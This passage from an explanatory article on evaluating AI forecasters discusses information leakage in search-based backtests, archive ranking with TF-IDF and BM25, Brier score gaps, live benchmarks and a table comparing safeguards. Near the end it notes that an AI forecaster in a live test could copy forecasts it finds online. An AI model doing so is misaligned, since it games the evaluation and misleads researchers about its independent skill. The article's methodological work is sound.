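With OpenForecaster's one-month gap, an article that reports the outcome can get through only if its date is more than a month too early. But the gap doesn't help if the question's resolution date is well after the event, which can happen because the questions come from news articles that sometimes report events late. If something happened in March and the question gives 1 June as its resolution date, a search up to 1 May can still find the answer. Chandak and colleagues never set the resolution date later than the article's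 publication date, and they reviewed the test questions by hand. The gap also deprives the forecaster of the last month of news, which is often the most useful.

Coverage is also incomplete. Reuters and the Associated Press no longer let Common Crawl collect their articles, because AI companies use such collections to train commercial models. Wang and colleagues' archive is still large, with about 20.1 million English news pages captured between September 2025 and the end of June 2026, plus 684 old revisions of Wikipedia articles.

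Researchers who have their own archive can also choose how to rank it. To avoid ranking bias, Paleka and colleagues suggest simple word matching, such as a method called TF-IDF. It gives each word of the query a weight in each page:

(number of times the word appears in the page) × log(N/n)

Here N is the number of pages in the archive and n is the number that contain the word. In an archive of 20 million pages, a single appearance of a word found in half of them adds about 0.7 to a page's score, using natural logarithms. A word found in only 2,000 pages adds about 9.2. The formula contains no knowledge of world events, so what happened in 2021 can't cause it to link "January 6th" with American politics.

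They also suggest using an embedding model from before the events in question. They warn that either remedy may make the search much worse. Word matching can miss an article headed "Crossing open to traffic again" when the query is "bridge reopening", and older embedding models are generally worse at matching meanings. OpenForecaster uses a recent embedding model, so some ranking bias may remain.

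Wang and colleagues rank their archive with BM25, a more refined word-matching formula, and calculate its word statistics only from pages before the cutoff. The same query always returns the same results. With this archive alone, the models improved about four fifths as much as they did with the archive and web search together, so any loss from simple ranking and limited coverage was modest.

Their results also give a rough estimate of how much the leaks that an LLM reviewer misses affect scores. On the 233 questions that every model answered in every setting, their accuracy figures convert to an average Brier score of about 0.195 with the archive and 0.187 with screened web search. Missed leaks could explain some of this 0.008 difference, but so could legitimate evidence that only the web search found. The leaks' effect could also exceed 0.008 if the archive had useful evidence that the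 web search lacked.

A difference of 0.008 is small compared with the differences of 0.030 to 0.144 that Tao and colleagues found, on other questions, between recorded results and results with only a date filter. But it is more than twice Bridgewater's lead over the superforecasters, so even good screening may not be enough to show which of two closely matched forecasters is better.

Web search helped most with questions on health, technology and culture, where the best evidence is often on company, regulator or trade sites. It could also mislead, as with a question on whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight by 15 September 2026. The launch didn't take place. With the archive, no model gave it more than a 40% chance. With web search, four models gave it between 50% and 75%, and two of them cited a second-hand report of a launch window on social media.

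### Waiting for the outcome

The outcome of an event that has not happened yet can't leak through search, training data or the choice of question. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark with hundreds of questions about such events, and scores the answers as outcomes become known. Alur and colleagues used settled ForecastBench questions for a backtest, but the benchmark itself is live. *FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a live benchmark that ranks AI agents in weekly rounds.

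The main drawback is the wait for scores, which can last months. FutureSearch points out that by the time they arrive, the news, the mix of questions and the competing systems have all changed, and nobody can run an earlier version of a forecaster on last quarter's questions for comparison. By contrast, a developer using the third edition of Bench to the Future gets 1,907 scores within hours.

Live tests also produce too few questions to tell good forecasters apart. FutureSearch's system led its strongest single-model rival by 0.010 in a backtest on 1,810 questions, with a margin of error of about 0.003. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so it would be about 0.007 with 300 questions, roughly the number in a season of a live tournament. The same lead would then only just be distinguishable from chance.

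In a live test, an AI forecaster can still copy other people's forecasts that it finds online. Paleka and colleagues argue that this makes a comparison with human forecasters circular. Researchers who want to measure independent skill therefore need to block prediction markets in these tests too.

FutureSearch uses backtests to develop its system and live tournaments to check it. A team that keeps adjusting a forecaster to the same past questions may end up with one that does well only on those questions, and a live tournament can expose this.

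The table shows how far each safeguard blocks the main routes by which later information gets through a search.

| Safeguard | Wrong or missing dates | Later edits | Newer headlines and live data | Ranking bias | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second date check | Partly | Only if the page shows the update | No | No | Undated pages |
| Blocking known sites | On those sites | On those sites | On those sites | No | Useful old figures |
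| Only sources with reliable dates | Mostly | No | No | No | Company, official and specialist pages |
| LLM judge | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | No | Fair evidence, and a bill for each new page |
| Archived copies and Wikipedia revisions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Many pages have no suitable copy |
| Snapshots with live Google ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Collection before the outcome |
| News archive with capture dates and word matching | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Narrower coverage and simpler search |
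| Live questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weeks or months of waiting, and no exact repeats |
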